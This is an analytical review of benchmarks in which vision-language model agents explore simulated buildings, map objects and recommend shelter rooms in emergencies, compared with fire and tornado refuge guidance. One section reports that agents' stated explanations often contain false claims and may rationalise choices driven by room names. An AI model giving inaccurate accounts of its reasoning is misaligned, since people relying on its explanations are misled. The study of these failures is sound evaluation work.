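Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both stopped early in 74% of episodes when a program kept their map, but in only 21% and 10%, respectively, when they had to remember everything themselves. This is puzzling because one would expect a stored map to help an agent notice what it has missed. Impatience doesn't explain the result well, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 spent the same share of its budget on the notes track as Gemini 4 Argon did.

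The models may have missed rooms because they lost count. The agent knows how many rooms the building has and names them itself, so if it enters a kitchen twice and lists it as both R2 and R5, it can reach the right total with a room still unvisited. With notes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave rooms an average of 1.1 surplus names per episode and GPT-6 Sol gave 1.3, compared with 0.0 and 0.1 without notes. Both models missed between one and two rooms per episode with notes, which roughly fits this explanation.

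La Malfa and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't fully explain the missed rooms for every model. Qwen3-VL 235B missed more than two rooms per episode but had only one surplus name. If the explanation is right for the two closed-weight models, the problem would be easy to fix, because the program that stores the map also tracks the robot's location and could reject a second name for the same place.

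### What the agents failed to write down

All ten models that ran on both tracks had lower map recall without notes. The drop was only 2 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 5 points for GPT-6 Sol, and neither drop remained statistically significant when the researchers averaged the results by building.

Without notes, the open-weight models' average map recall fell from 56% to 29%. Of that 27-point drop, 15 points came from additional objects that the models never recorded, and 12 came from objects that they recorded and later lost.

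Forgetting matters less than this suggests. Even with a program that forgets nothing, the final maps of the open-weight models lacked 44% of the objects that had been in view. Of every 100 objects in view on the full-history track, about 59 never appeared correctly in any of these models' maps, 12 appeared and later dropped out, and 29 remained to the end. A better memory would recover the 12, but most of the loss happens earlier, when the model fails to recognise an object or doesn't record it properly.

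The dividing line is inexact because the researchers asked for a map only every ten steps. If a model noticed a first-aid kit at step two but forgot it by step ten, the kit counts as never written down.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 also depended heavily on the notes. Without them, it wrote down 55% of the objects it saw and kept 76% of those, but it also saw much more of the building. Multiplying object coverage by recall gives a rough estimate of the share of the building's objects that each model had correctly on its map. Notes raised this share from about 34% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and lowered it from about 45% to 38% for GPT-6 Sol.

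Stored notes also preserve mistakes. The program keeps each entry until the model deletes or overwrites it, so duplicates and invented objects can pile up. Llama 4 Scout's precision was 67% without notes and 21% with them. At 21%, the map has nearly four false entries for every true one, too many to rely on when looking for a first-aid kit.

The object positions were often inaccurate too. With notes, seven of the eight open-weight models would have placed objects more accurately by recording where the robot stood when it first saw each one. Gemini 4 Argon's typical error was 0.56 metres, compared with about 3 metres for that method. Choosing a shelter room may not require coordinates, but a rescuer looking for something in smoke would need them.

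### Larger buildings and distant rooms

Models remembered less in the schools, which were by far the largest buildings, with an average floor area of 262 square metres. Open-weight models retained 65% of what they had written down in schools, compared with 75% to 76% in the other types of building. Closed-weight models retained 78% in schools and 87% to 92% elsewhere. The open-weight models also saw a smaller share of the objects in schools.

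Size may not be the only reason retention was lower in larger buildings. The schools held about 205 objects each, many of them similar desks and chairs in rows, which are easy to confuse. When the researchers left the schools out, retention still tended to fall as buildings got larger, but the trend was no longer statistically significant. No building had more than six rooms, so we can't tell from these results how the models would do in a hospital or an office tower.

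The starting room strongly influenced which rooms an agent saw. The open-weight models with notes visited 65% of the rooms one doorway from the start but only 24% of those two or more doorways away. The closed-weight models with notes visited 90% and 68%, respectively. Only the closed-weight models without notes explored almost evenly, visiting 97% of the near rooms and 94% of the distant ones.

The agent may recommend only rooms it has entered, so if two groups of visitors switched on the same open-weight agent at opposite ends of a clinic, each would probably get advice mainly about its own end of the building.

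An agent's room coverage can vary between runs even when it starts from the same place. When the researchers repeated runs with identical settings, GPT-6 Sol's coverage differed by an average of 14 points between the two attempts, almost as much as the 16 points between different starting rooms. Gemini 4 Argon's coverage differed by 2 points. For a model like GPT-6 Sol, one successful trial run in a building is weak evidence that the next will go as well.

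### Darkness, smoke and unreliable motion

La Malfa and colleagues simulated a power cut by dimming every light in the building to about 4 lux or, at the stronger level, to the 1 lux of emergency lighting. The simulated camera automatically brightened the picture, as a real one would, which made it grainy.

For smoke, they reduced the contrast of objects with distance. The share of contrast that survives over a distance *d* is

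e^(−β*d*), where β = −ln(0.05) / *V*.

*V* is the visibility, the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. The researchers used visibilities of 10, 5 and 2.5 metres. At the lowest visibility, an object keeps about 30% of its contrast at one metre and about 9% at two metres. They also made the smoke two and a half times denser above a height of 1.9 metres, because hot smoke rises.

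Motion noise made the robot turn and move slightly inaccurately and misjudge how far it had gone, so its reported position drifted from its true one. After a scripted route of 40 actions at the stronger noise level, the reported position was off by 0.56 to 2.15 metres.

Each condition impaired a different stage, as these changes from normal runs show. The changes are for the notes track, with each condition at its strongest level.

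| Change at the strongest level | Objects seen, open / closed | Map recall, open / closed |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness (about 1 lux) | −7 / −12 points | −28 / −31 points |
| Smoke (2.5 m visibility) | −25 / −39 points | −16 / −14 points |
| Motion noise | +4 / +1 points | −2 / −1 points |

Most objects were still detectable in the dark. The researchers tested whether 117 large objects were detectable in fixed views at 1 lux, and 104 passed. The models had these objects in view but failed to record them correctly. Emergency lighting that lets people follow a marked route is evidently too dim for these models to inventory a room.

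In the thickest smoke, only 30 of the 117 objects stayed detectable, and the closed-weight models' coverage, the share of a building's objects they saw, fell from 65% to about 26%. Coverage barely changed at a visibility of 10 metres, which the researchers give as the usual threshold for safe evacuation in large spaces. At 5 metres, the threshold for small rooms, it fell by 8 percentage points for open-weight models and 14 for closed-weight ones.

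A real robot would probably do worse in smoke than the simulated one. In the simulation, the robot could still go through a doorway hidden by smoke if the model named that doorway in its command. The smoke therefore limited what the models could see, but it never caused the robot to hit a wall.

Motion noise mostly affected coordinates. It added 0.23 metres to the average position error of the closed-weight models. Gemini 4 Argon's positions had been the most accurate, but its error grew by 60%, compared with about 12% for each of the other two models. The open-weight models showed no significant change, but this doesn't mean they are robust, because their positions were already wrong by about 4 metres in normal conditions.

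None of the three conditions significantly changed how well the agents chose among the rooms they had entered, although in thick smoke they reached the safest rooms less often. The researchers applied each condition separately and kept it constant throughout each run. A fire that cuts the power produces smoke and darkness together, and the smoke gets thicker while the robot is still exploring. The experiment can't show whether the losses would simply add up or be worse in combination.

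### Poor exploring or poor understanding?

An agent may produce a bad map because it chose a bad route or because it misunderstood what it saw along the way. EMRD can't fully separate these causes, because each model sees only what is on its own route. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose framework EMRD builds on, introduced a way to separate them.

Researchers placed models in three connected rooms with four objects in each and gave them up to 20 steps to explore. The models then answered nine kinds of question, such as which direction one object lies from another. In a second condition, instead of exploring, the models received observations that a simple scripted program had collected and answered the same kinds of question. If a model does better with the program's observations, its own exploration caused the lower score.

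| Average score, % | Own exploration | Program's exploration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, pictures | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, pictures | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.0 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.5 | 86.5 |

Both models did better when the program explored for them. In the picture version, the program needed about nine steps, while the models took between about 14 and 20. GPT-5.2 tended to go to each new door as soon as it saw one, leaving the current room half inspected, and it often stopped exploring too soon. Gemini 3 Pro usually turned on the spot to look around before moving on, and its performance dropped less when it explored for itself.

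Zhang and colleagues' claim that active exploration is the bottleneck is fair for the text version, where the models read descriptions of what lies in front of them, but less convincing for the picture version. Three human volunteers who explored the picture version for themselves scored 96.4%. GPT-5.2 scored 11 points higher with the program's observations than when it explored for itself, but it was still almost 40 points behind the volunteers. Most of the remaining gap must come from reading the pictures or combining them into a map.

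The models' scores rose to about 95% when the researchers gave them the true map, so using a map was the easy part of the task. In the outdoor benchmark, by contrast, an accurate graph of the town sometimes made an operator's directions worse. The tasks and formats were different, so a correct map can evidently help a great deal, but it may not always.

The models' own maps also became less accurate over time. The models often recorded an object's position correctly, then replaced it with a wrong one a few steps later. This differs from forgetting in EMRD, where the object disappears from the map, but the practical result is the same.

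Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could detect changes in a place they had already explored, which EMRD cannot test because its buildings stay the same. After the models had explored, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects and sent the models back to find the changes. With text, both models found nearly all of them. With pictures, GPT-5.2 scored 68% at identifying moved objects and 14% at identifying turned ones. Even when the models had the new arrangement in view, they tended to keep the old one on their maps.

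A door that has shut since the agent entered is about as small a change as a chair turned to face the other way, and much harder to notice than a corridor full of smoke. The turned chair is harmless in a fire, but an agent that still remembers the door as open would send people to a closed door.

Poor exploration lowered scores more when there were more rooms. With pictures, GPT-5.2 scored about 8 points lower using its own exploration than using the program's in two rooms, and about 12 points lower in four. Gemini 3 Pro's gap grew from less than 1 point to about 5. Both models are older than the closed-weight models in EMRD, so the exact numbers are out of date.

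### Why models stop looking

Earlier models also stopped exploring too soon. *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (2024) describes a game in which models explored a map of connected rooms. Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 tended to stop about halfway, and in one example Claude 3 stopped after seeing four of eight rooms.

Language models also tend to settle too early in tasks that don't involve buildings. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs that sample widely, then concentrate on the best option, consistently beat language models on several interactive tasks. When the task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, models often settled on a nearby peak and used their remaining attempts around it. An agent that stops at the first acceptable shelter room is doing something similar.

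Training agents to complete tasks may make them explore less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that such training reduced the share of important places, objects and states that Qwen3-4B discovered when left to explore freely, from 28.5% to 18.8%. This is plausible because training that rewards finishing a task gives no extra reward for looking around once the model can finish. But the experiment used a small model in text environments, so it doesn't show that the same happened to Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol.

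Poor exploration matters more in some tasks than in others. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on grid maps where each model had to find a set of tasks and complete them in the right order. They replaced all meaningful names with symbols so that a model couldn't guess, for example, that a pan would be in the kitchen. They counted a move as an error if no reasonable strategy would include it, as when a model kept circling through areas it already knew.

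Models that made fewer exploration errors succeeded far more often. Exploration error, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947), while errors in using what a model had already found accounted for less than 1%. The design of the task partly guarantees this result, because a model can't complete a task it hasn't found. But choosing a shelter has the same structure, because an agent can't benefit from the best room if it never enters it.

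Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every map in that study. Together with Gemini 4 Argon's results in EMRD, this is good evidence that incomplete exploration isn't inherent to language models. The fault is common, but some current models mostly avoid it.

### Keeping the map outside the model

The best-supported remedy is to have a program keep track of what the agent has found. In EMRD, stored notes raised recall for every model, but two of the best models also stopped early more often with them. Park and colleagues gave their models lists of the cells they had visited, the neighbouring cells they hadn't, and the state of each task, and both kinds of error fell significantly.

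The difference between these notes may be important. EMRD's program stored rooms and objects, but not which directions the agent had already looked in or which doorways it had never used. With a list of unvisited cells, an agent can see directly that it hasn't finished exploring. No experiment has compared the two kinds of notes in the same building, so such a list is worth testing but can't be relied on yet.

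A program can also decide which places are worth considering. Schwartz, Kondo and How (2025), in *Efficient Navigation in Unknown Indoor Environments with Vision-Language Models*, divided the work in this way:

1. The robot's sensors build a map that marks each cell as free, occupied or unknown.
2. A program finds the frontiers, which are free cells next to unknown ones, and groups them into a few candidate destinations.
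3. A VLM receives the map as a picture and estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to the goal fastest. It does this three times, and the program takes the median of its answers.
4. A conventional planner drives the robot to the candidate with the highest score, and the cycle starts again.

In a simulated office, adding advice from a VLM, GPT-4.1, to the planner shortened the robot's average route from 42.0 to 37.9 metres, about 10%. The VLM helped the robot avoid side rooms that were dead ends. The test had 15 runs in one office, and the robot already knew where its goal was, so it didn't have to inspect every room. Schwartz and colleagues also found two problems that would be worse in a fire: the VLM was slow, and its advice got worse when the map contained large errors or too much unknown space.

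For a shelter search, the list of frontiers may be more useful than the ranking. A program could prevent the agent from stopping while a frontier remains, which would address Qwen3-VL 235B's main fault. It could also plan the route to that frontier, which would help Mistral Small. La Malfa and colleagues gave their agents no planner so that every failure would come from the model, so EMRD can't measure how many of those failures a planner would prevent.

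*Theory of Space* also suggests that an ordinary program could do the exploring. Its scripted program turned at each location until it had seen everything and then moved on, and models that received its observations did better than models that explored for themselves. A VLM could then concentrate on recognising hazards, where it is more useful. It would still be unreliable in the dark, where the models failed to record objects that were in view, and none of these studies tested a planner or a scripted explorer in smoke.

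Requiring an agent to see everything can also leave it too little time to finish its task. *MLFM* (2025) presents a robot that keeps a detailed map while searching unfamiliar places for a described object. When the share of the available time it spent exploring before relying on the map was raised from 20% to 80%, the proportion of failures caused by picking the wrong target on the map fell from 26% to 8%, but the proportion caused by running out of time rose from 49% to 63%. Overall success fell from 43.6% to 39.7%, and the robot did best when it spent 40% of its time exploring. In an evacuation, the right share would depend on how fast the fire was spreading, since people could be left waiting in a corridor filling with smoke while the robot checked every room.

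## Choosing a shelter room: evidence, room names and stated reasons

When EMRD's robot stops exploring, it has to name a shelter room and explain the choice. La Malfa and colleagues checked whether the robot had passed over a room that was better by the four criteria in its instructions. They could not simply mark the answer right or wrong, because the criteria are unranked and can favour different rooms.

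### Scoring a choice without a right answer

For scoring, each criterion became a way of comparing two rooms:

- Hazards: a room without any object from a fixed list of things that burn, cut or give off fumes beats a room that has one.
- Passage: an ordinary room beats a corridor.
- Access: the researchers add up the doorways people would have to cross to reach the room from every other room, and the lower total wins.
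- Space: the larger floor area wins, but areas within 10% of each other count as equal.

One room dominates another if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. A choice passes if the chosen room is undominated, meaning that no other room dominates it.

Take the invented four-room office again, and suppose that its rooms lie in a row, each opening into the next.

| Room | Hazard | Corridor | Doorways from the other rooms | Area |
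|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | none | no | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 25 m² |
| Kitchenette | coffee machine | no | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 12 m² |
| Meeting room | none | no | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 18 m² |
| Workspace | none | no | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 45 m² |

The meeting room is a better choice than the kitchenette because it is larger, is just as easy to reach and has no coffee machine. The workspace is a better choice than the reception, which is smaller and no easier to reach. Neither the meeting room nor the workspace is better overall, because one is easier to reach and the other has more space. An agent passes if it names either.

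Suppose the agent starts in the reception, enters the kitchenette and stops there. Neither room dominates the other, because the reception is larger and has no coffee machine, but the kitchenette is easier to reach. The agent will therefore pass the test whichever room it names, as would a random choice between the two. Yet both are poor choices, because the office has two better rooms that the agent never found.

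La Malfa and colleagues therefore report two scores. The first compares the chosen room only with the rooms the agent entered, which separates the agent's judgement from its exploration. The second compares the chosen room with every room in the building. For each score, they also give a random baseline, which is the score an agent would get by picking at random among the rooms it had entered.

The score for entered rooms counts only the hazards that the agent saw. This is fair to an agent that judges well on limited information, but it also lets an agent choose a kitchen without penalty if it never turned towards the stove.

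### Better than chance, but not by much

Agents ended almost every episode by naming a room they had entered. The exceptions were InternVL3.5, which did so in 79% of episodes, and GLM-4.6V without notes, which did so in 83%. The table shows how often the chosen room was undominated on the notes track, with the random baseline in brackets.

| Undominated choices, % (random baseline) | Among rooms entered | Among all rooms |
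|---|---|---|
| Open-weight average | 75 (66) | 56 (50) |
| Closed-weight average | 64 (49) | 62 (47) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74 (42) | 74 (42) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64 (51) | 60 (49) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55 (53) | 53 (51) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73 (56) | 65 (51) |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 80 (67) | 61 (50) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 72 (76) | 44 (50) |

The closed-weight models passed less often than the open-weight ones on the first score, but their test was harder. They had entered more rooms, so each choice had more alternatives, and a random choice would have passed only 49% of the time.

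One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score each group covered. The open-weight models covered (75 − 66) / (100 − 66), or 26%, and the closed-weight models covered (64 − 49) / (100 − 49), or 29%, so by this measure the two groups judged about equally well. The closed-weight models varied widely, from 55% for Gemini 4 Argon to 4% for GPT-6 Sol.

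For people waiting for advice, the score for the whole building matters more. Qwen3-VL 235B had one of the two highest scores among the rooms it entered, at 80%, but its score fell to 61% when the comparison included the rooms it had missed. Gemini 4 Argon stayed at 74% because it had missed almost no rooms. Mistral Small did worse than chance on both scores. It chose its starting room in 70% of episodes, compared with 54% expected by chance, so it often seems to have recommended the place where it happened to be.

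With only 16 buildings, the margins of error for individual models are wide, between 9 and 15 points either way on the first score. GPT-6 Sol was barely above chance with stored notes, but without them it scored 70% against a baseline of 44%. These runs don't show whether the notes hurt its judgement or a good part of the difference is luck.

The random baseline looks too high. La Malfa and colleagues list 22 undominated rooms among the 80 in their buildings, so an agent that had entered every room and chose at random should pick one of the 22 a little over a quarter of the time. Gemini 4 Argon entered every room when it ran without notes, but its random baseline was 41%. The scoring must therefore accept some rooms that aren't on the list.

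Corridors are the most likely candidates. None appears on the list, but a central corridor is usually the easiest room to reach, and when it is, no other room can dominate it. If the scoring accepts corridors, an agent could pass by telling people to stand in the passage it was instructed to keep free.

### Which rooms the models liked

The models chose one type of room most often in each type of building. On average, they chose the living room in 57% of episodes in homes, the meeting room in 42% in offices, the waiting room in 66% in clinics and a classroom in 42% in schools.

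These choices mostly fit the criteria in clinics and schools. The waiting room is undominated in three of the four clinics, and at least two classrooms are undominated in every school. But in two of the four homes, the only room on the researchers' list is a bedroom. In the four offices, the better room is usually the open workspace, and the meeting room is on the list in only one.

This pattern is consistent with the models relying on a semantic prior such as "meeting rooms are where people gather", but an agent that never entered the workspace may have had nothing better to choose. Finding out how much the name affects the choice requires changing the name while keeping the room the same.

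### The name-swap test

La Malfa and colleagues did this by asking each model to repeat its final decision from an edited record of the same run. They used the runs with stored notes and worked as follows:

1. They took the last message that the model had received in a finished run and added an instruction to name a room now.
2. They sent this message to the model without further changes, to measure how often its answer varied by itself.
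3. They picked another room from the map at random, of a different type from the chosen one. In a second copy of the message they swapped the type names of the two rooms, both in the list of rooms and in the model's reasoning from its last three steps.
4. They left the room numbers, objects, doorways and picture as they were, and counted how often the model moved to the room that now had the old choice's name.

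In one of the homes, for example, a model might have chosen R4, a living room, and the random pick might be R1, a bedroom. After the swap, the map lists R1 as the living room and R4 as the bedroom, but the furniture stays where it was. The model will stay with R4 if it goes by the furniture and move to R1 if it goes by the name.

| Moved to the other room, % | Runs | Same prompt | Names swapped | Significant |
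|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 71 | 1 | 41 | yes |
| GLM-4.6V | 71 | 6 | 41 | yes |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58 | 22 | 53 | yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78 | 4 | 35 | yes |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77 | 3 | 30 | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79 | 1 | 25 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80 | 5 | 25 | yes |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 48 | 15 | 31 | no |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 45 | 11 | 24 | no |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49 | 10 | 20 | no |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80 | 5 | 5 | no |

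On average, the open-weight models followed the name in 33% of runs, compared with 9% when the prompt stayed the same. The closed-weight models followed it in 22%, compared with 5%. The effect was significant for seven of the eleven models. Three of the other four also changed their choice more often after the swap, but they had fewer than 50 usable runs each, which may have been too few to detect an effect. The fourth, Gemini 4 Argon, showed no effect.

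La Malfa and colleagues conclude that room names often override what the agent saw. That is fair for a model such as Qwen3-VL 235B, where the choice moved only after the room names were swapped in 28 runs and only without the swap in none. Across all the models, though, the swap did not move the choice to the other room in most runs.

It can also be reasonable to trust a room's name when it conflicts with the list of objects. The agent had named each room itself while standing inside and looking around, and its object lists were often much worse evidence. On the open-weight models' maps, only 44% of the entries were true on average.

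If a room called a "living room" contains a bed and no sofa, an adviser should notice the conflict and look again. The test didn't allow this because it required the model to decide at once, but an agent in a real building could go back or ask a visitor what is in the room.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model was reading the label off the map or following its own earlier words, because they swapped the names in both the map and the model's recent reasoning. The test also doesn't directly show what happens when the sign on a door is wrong, because the labels came from the agent and not from the building.

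### What the objects contribute

Two more versions of the final message show that room names only partly explain the models' choices. In one, the researchers replaced every room type with "Other" but kept the objects, which changed few decisions. The open-weight models still made their original choice in 65% of runs and the closed-weight models in 73%, compared with 75% and 77% when the prompt stayed the same.

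In the other version, the researchers removed the objects, the recent steps and the picture, and left only the list of rooms with their types and doorways. The models still made their original choice in 60% and 62% of runs, well above chance. The doorways may explain some of this, because a model can use them to work out which room is easiest to reach.

In an ordinary building, a room called a kitchen contains a stove, so an agent will usually reach the same answer whether it relies on the room's name or its contents. We therefore can't tell from a high score in ordinary buildings whether the agent is judging rooms by their contents. The answers differ only when a room's contents don't match its name.

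The version without names may slightly overstate the objects' influence. It kept the model's recent reasoning, which could already have mentioned R4 as the best room so far, and a model can repeat that choice without using any information about the objects.

Gemini 4 Argon's results fit this account well. Given only the names and doorways, it made its original choice in 70% of runs, so names predict its decisions about as well as they predict any other model's. But when the names and the objects disagreed, it didn't follow the names. Its map was by far the most accurate, and an agent with a reliable list of objects has less need of room names. Unlike the other two closed-weight models, it could also reason before answering, but reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-4.6V reasoned too and was among the models most easily swayed by the names.

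These results suggest hiding the room types from the agent when it makes its final choice, as a precaution against misleading labels. This would change few decisions. However, the researchers measured only whether the choice stayed the same in this condition, not whether it was a good one, so someone would have to test the precaution before using it.

### When the stated reasons are false

The robot is told to explain its choice using the four criteria and what it saw. It might say that the meeting room has no stove, is larger than the reception and can be reached through one door. La Malfa and colleagues wrote a parser that picks out claims about objects, hazards, room types, doorways and sizes, and compares each one with the robot's observations and the building's layout.

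On the notes track, 23% to 40% of checkable claims were wrong, depending on the model. The parser found 5,535 claims in 1,680 runs, or about three per explanation. If a quarter of the claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an explanation with three claims has only a 42% chance of being entirely true. In practice, errors probably cluster in some explanations, so the chance would be higher.

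To validate the parser, one of the researchers labelled 200 randomly chosen claims as right, wrong or unverifiable without seeing the parser's labels. The labels matched for 94% of the claims, and the parser never marked a wrong claim as right. In most of the disagreements, the parser marked a claim as too vague to verify, such as a mention of "lab hazards", while the researcher labelled it right or wrong. The parser leaves unverifiable claims out of the score. A second human judge would have made the check stronger, but nothing in this one suggests that the error rates are an artefact of the parser.

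Gemini 4 Argon explored and mapped better than any other model but had the lowest claim accuracy, 60% with notes and 64% without. The reason is unknown. An agent that has seen the whole building may make more ambitious claims, such as that a room is the largest of five, and get more of them wrong than an agent that only mentions a table. Sorting the errors by type of claim would test this explanation.

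Whatever the reason, accurate explanations did not go together with good choices. GLM-4.6V was among the most accurate in its claims, at 77%, but its choices on the notes track were only 2 points better than chance. A false reason may arise in several ways, and they have different implications for the choice:

- The agent misread the room and chose it because of the mistake. It may have taken a small room for a large one, in which case the reason is false but really did drive the choice.
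- The agent chose the room for one reason, such as its name, and then wrote down others that sounded suitable.
- The agent had good evidence for the choice and added a false detail that made no difference.

Checking whether an agent's stated reason is true doesn't show whether that reason caused its choice. An agent may correctly say that a room has no hazards when it actually picked the room because of its name. The name-swap test gives better evidence about causes because it changes only the room names and measures whether the decision changes. The same method would work on stated reasons. If an agent says it avoided a room because of the microwave, researchers could delete the microwave from its map and ask again. The revised EMRD didn't include this test, although the first version altered prompts for a similar purpose.

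The false claims matter even when the choice is good. A visitor who reads that a room has no windows and then finds two may leave, even if it was the best room available. Checking the explanation against the agent's notes before anyone reads it would catch some contradictions, but it would miss any error that is also in the notes. The researchers' parser could instead compare explanations with the building's true layout.

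### How the criteria compare with professional guidance

The four criteria leave out much of what makes a good refuge in a fire. British government guidance, quoted in Designing Buildings' *Refuge*, defines a refuge as a place of reasonable safety where disabled people and others who may need help can wait before reaching total safety. Under the guidance, a refuge should also lead directly to a fire-resisting escape route.

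EMRD's access criterion measures movement from the rest of the building into the room, so it favours central rooms, which may be the furthest from an exit. Because the outside doors are removed, the scoring cannot account for the next stage of the escape.

A refuge also depends on how the building is built. Welsh Government's *Approved Document B (Fire safety) Volume 2* (2018) includes diagrams of a refuge in a stairway and of one formed by compartmentation (dividing a building with fire-resisting walls and floors). The aims of HM Government's *Approved Document B Volume 2* (2026), a consultation draft of the guidance for England, include sufficient fire separation within buildings and restricting the unseen spread of fire and smoke through cavities. EMRD's scoring doesn't account for any of these features, and a camera would rarely reveal them, because a fire-resisting wall can look like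 any other and cavities are hidden.

The hazards that count in the scoring are mostly household items. In four of the 16 buildings the only hazard is a coffee machine, and in six others the only hazards are a coffee machine and a microwave. These appliances are always in the kitchenette, the staff room or the teachers' room. A fixed list of objects makes automatic scoring possible, and few people would recommend a kitchen as a place to gather. But once something else is on fire, smoke under the door is a far greater danger than a coffee machine. Smoke never made a room a worse choice under the scoring, even in the runs that simulated it.

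They also rescored the choices with hazards ranked above everything else, and the scores changed by at most 4 points, so the results don't depend much on how the four criteria are weighted. This rescoring doesn't test the effect of adding a missing criterion, such as fire resistance.

The passage and space criteria conflict with OSHA's tornado advice, and following them in a tornado could be dangerous. FEMA's *Tornado Protection* (2009) describes a tornado that struck a high school in Xenia, Ohio, in 1974. Students were rehearsing in the auditorium when a classmate warned them, and they ran to a nearby corridor. The roofs over the auditorium and both gyms collapsed, and two school buses came to rest on the stage. The small interior spaces survived. Under EMRD's rules, the auditorium would have ranked above the corridor on both passage and space.

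FEMA's *Observations on Tornado Refuge Areas, Hardened Areas, and Safe Rooms* (2013) supports OSHA's advice on corridors and small interior rooms, and adds that good refuge areas usually have reinforced masonry or concrete walls without glass. La Malfa and colleagues do not list windows as a hazard in any of their buildings. An agent that rejected a room because of its windows would get no credit for it, since the parser treats hazards outside its list as unverifiable.

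Whether a corridor protects people depends on its construction and direction, which can't be inferred from its name, so it would be a mistake to replace an agent's existing prior with the assumption that corridors are safe. At Xenia, the east-west corridors became wind tunnels because their western entrances had nothing to block the wind. In 1999, another tornado wrecked the central corridor of an elementary school in Moore, Oklahoma. The corridor's walls were lightly framed and had a row of windows along the top.

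Professional guidance also treats space differently. *Safe Refuge Areas*, a guide on the website of Nashville's city government, cites FEMA's recommendation of 5 square feet for each person standing or seated and 10 for each wheelchair user. This is a minimum, and space beyond it doesn't make a room better. Five square feet is just under half a square metre, so the 18-square-metre meeting room in the invented office could hold almost 40 people standing or seated. Every room is large enough for the four visitors in the reception. If the scoring treated space as a minimum, the workspace would lose its only advantage and the meeting room would dominate all the others.

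FEMA leaves the choice to a qualified architect or engineer, who reviews the construction drawings and inspects the building before any storm. An agent with a camera and 40 actions can't do that work during an alarm. If an engineer has already done it, the agent only needs to know which room the engineer chose and direct people there. FEMA warns that people may still be injured or killed in the area selected.

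## Why agreement does not show that a room is safe

If no engineer has chosen a refuge in advance, a building manager might ask several agents and send people to the room most of them name. Second opinions from people often help in this way, but agents can agree because they learned the same assumptions in training or received the same briefing. Five answers may then contain little more information than one.

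For example, La Malfa and colleagues ran the first version of EMRD, from August 2026, on seven models in a single simulated office with an entrance, a conference room, an open office area and a kitchen. Each model had 80 runs, 20 from each room, with up to 50 steps per run. Unlike the prompt in the revised version, this one listed the furniture in every room. Before taking a step, the agent could read that the conference room had a large table and eight chairs, and that the kitchen had a microwave and a toaster.

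### Two favourite rooms

The first two columns of figures are averages over the four starting rooms. The last column is the share of the chosen room's objects that were on the agent's final map.

| Model | Chose entrance, % | Chose conference room, % | Never entered the chosen room, % | Chosen room's objects on map, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 5 | 12.5 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 15 | 6.2 | 34 |
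| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 | 60 | 5.1 | 86 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25 | 74 | 7.6 | 30 |
| Ovis2-34B | 9 | 76 | 30.1 | 33 |
| Pixtral-12B | 20 | 6 | 47.9 | 48 |
| InternVL3-14B | 23 | 20 | 23.8 | 38 |

Five of the seven models chose one room clearly more often than the others. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly chose the entrance, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-VL-32B and Ovis2-34B mostly chose the conference room. Pixtral-12B chose the office area most often, and almost half of InternVL3-14B's answers didn't match any of the four rooms.

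The models also gave different reasons. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 typically explained that the entrance was closest to the exit. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B typically cited the conference room's space and its distance from the kitchen appliances. Either reason could be right, depending on the hazard. But if one room was the safest, at least two of these models were wrong most of the time, and how often each model repeated its answer doesn't show which ones.

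The repeated runs also add less evidence than they seem to. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model except Claude Opus 4.8, so those models nearly always gave their most likely answer. Twenty runs from the same room therefore provide little more evidence than one, and GPT-5.4's 80 runs are closer to four observations than to 80.

Textures and colours, which have nothing to do with safety, also affected how much the runs agreed. When the researchers changed them in the office, Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference for the conference room rose from 60% to 89%, and Qwen3-VL-32B's rose from 74% to 91%. Qwen3-VL-32B also named a room it had never entered in 15% of runs, up from 7.6%. That increase is only about six runs and may be chance, but the stronger agreement didn't come from more careful inspection.

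### Rooms that the agents never entered

In 10 of its 80 runs, GPT-5.4 recommended a room it had never entered. It chose something other than the entrance only four times, so in at least six of those ten runs it must have recommended an entrance it hadn't visited. Ovis2-34B recommended a room it had never entered in almost a third of its runs, and Pixtral-12B did so in almost half.

These choices had some basis, because the agent had read the furniture list. A list of chairs can support a claim that a room has seats, but the agent can't use it to find out whether the room is full of smoke, the door is locked, or somebody has moved the chairs.

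La Malfa and colleagues measured how much the agent knew about its chosen room with local and global spatial grounding scores. The local score is the share of the room's real objects that are on the agent's final map. The global score is the number of those mapped objects divided by the number of all objects on the map. Suppose the agent chooses the entrance, which has six objects, and has mapped five of them along with 20 objects elsewhere. Its local score is 5/6, or 0.83, and its global score is 5/25, or 0.20.

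The global score is hard to interpret because it depends on how much furniture the room has. An agent that inspects a sparse entrance thoroughly will still get a low global score if it has also mapped a crowded office. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.74 on the local score but 0.22 on the global one, and the researchers attribute the low global score to the sparse entrance.

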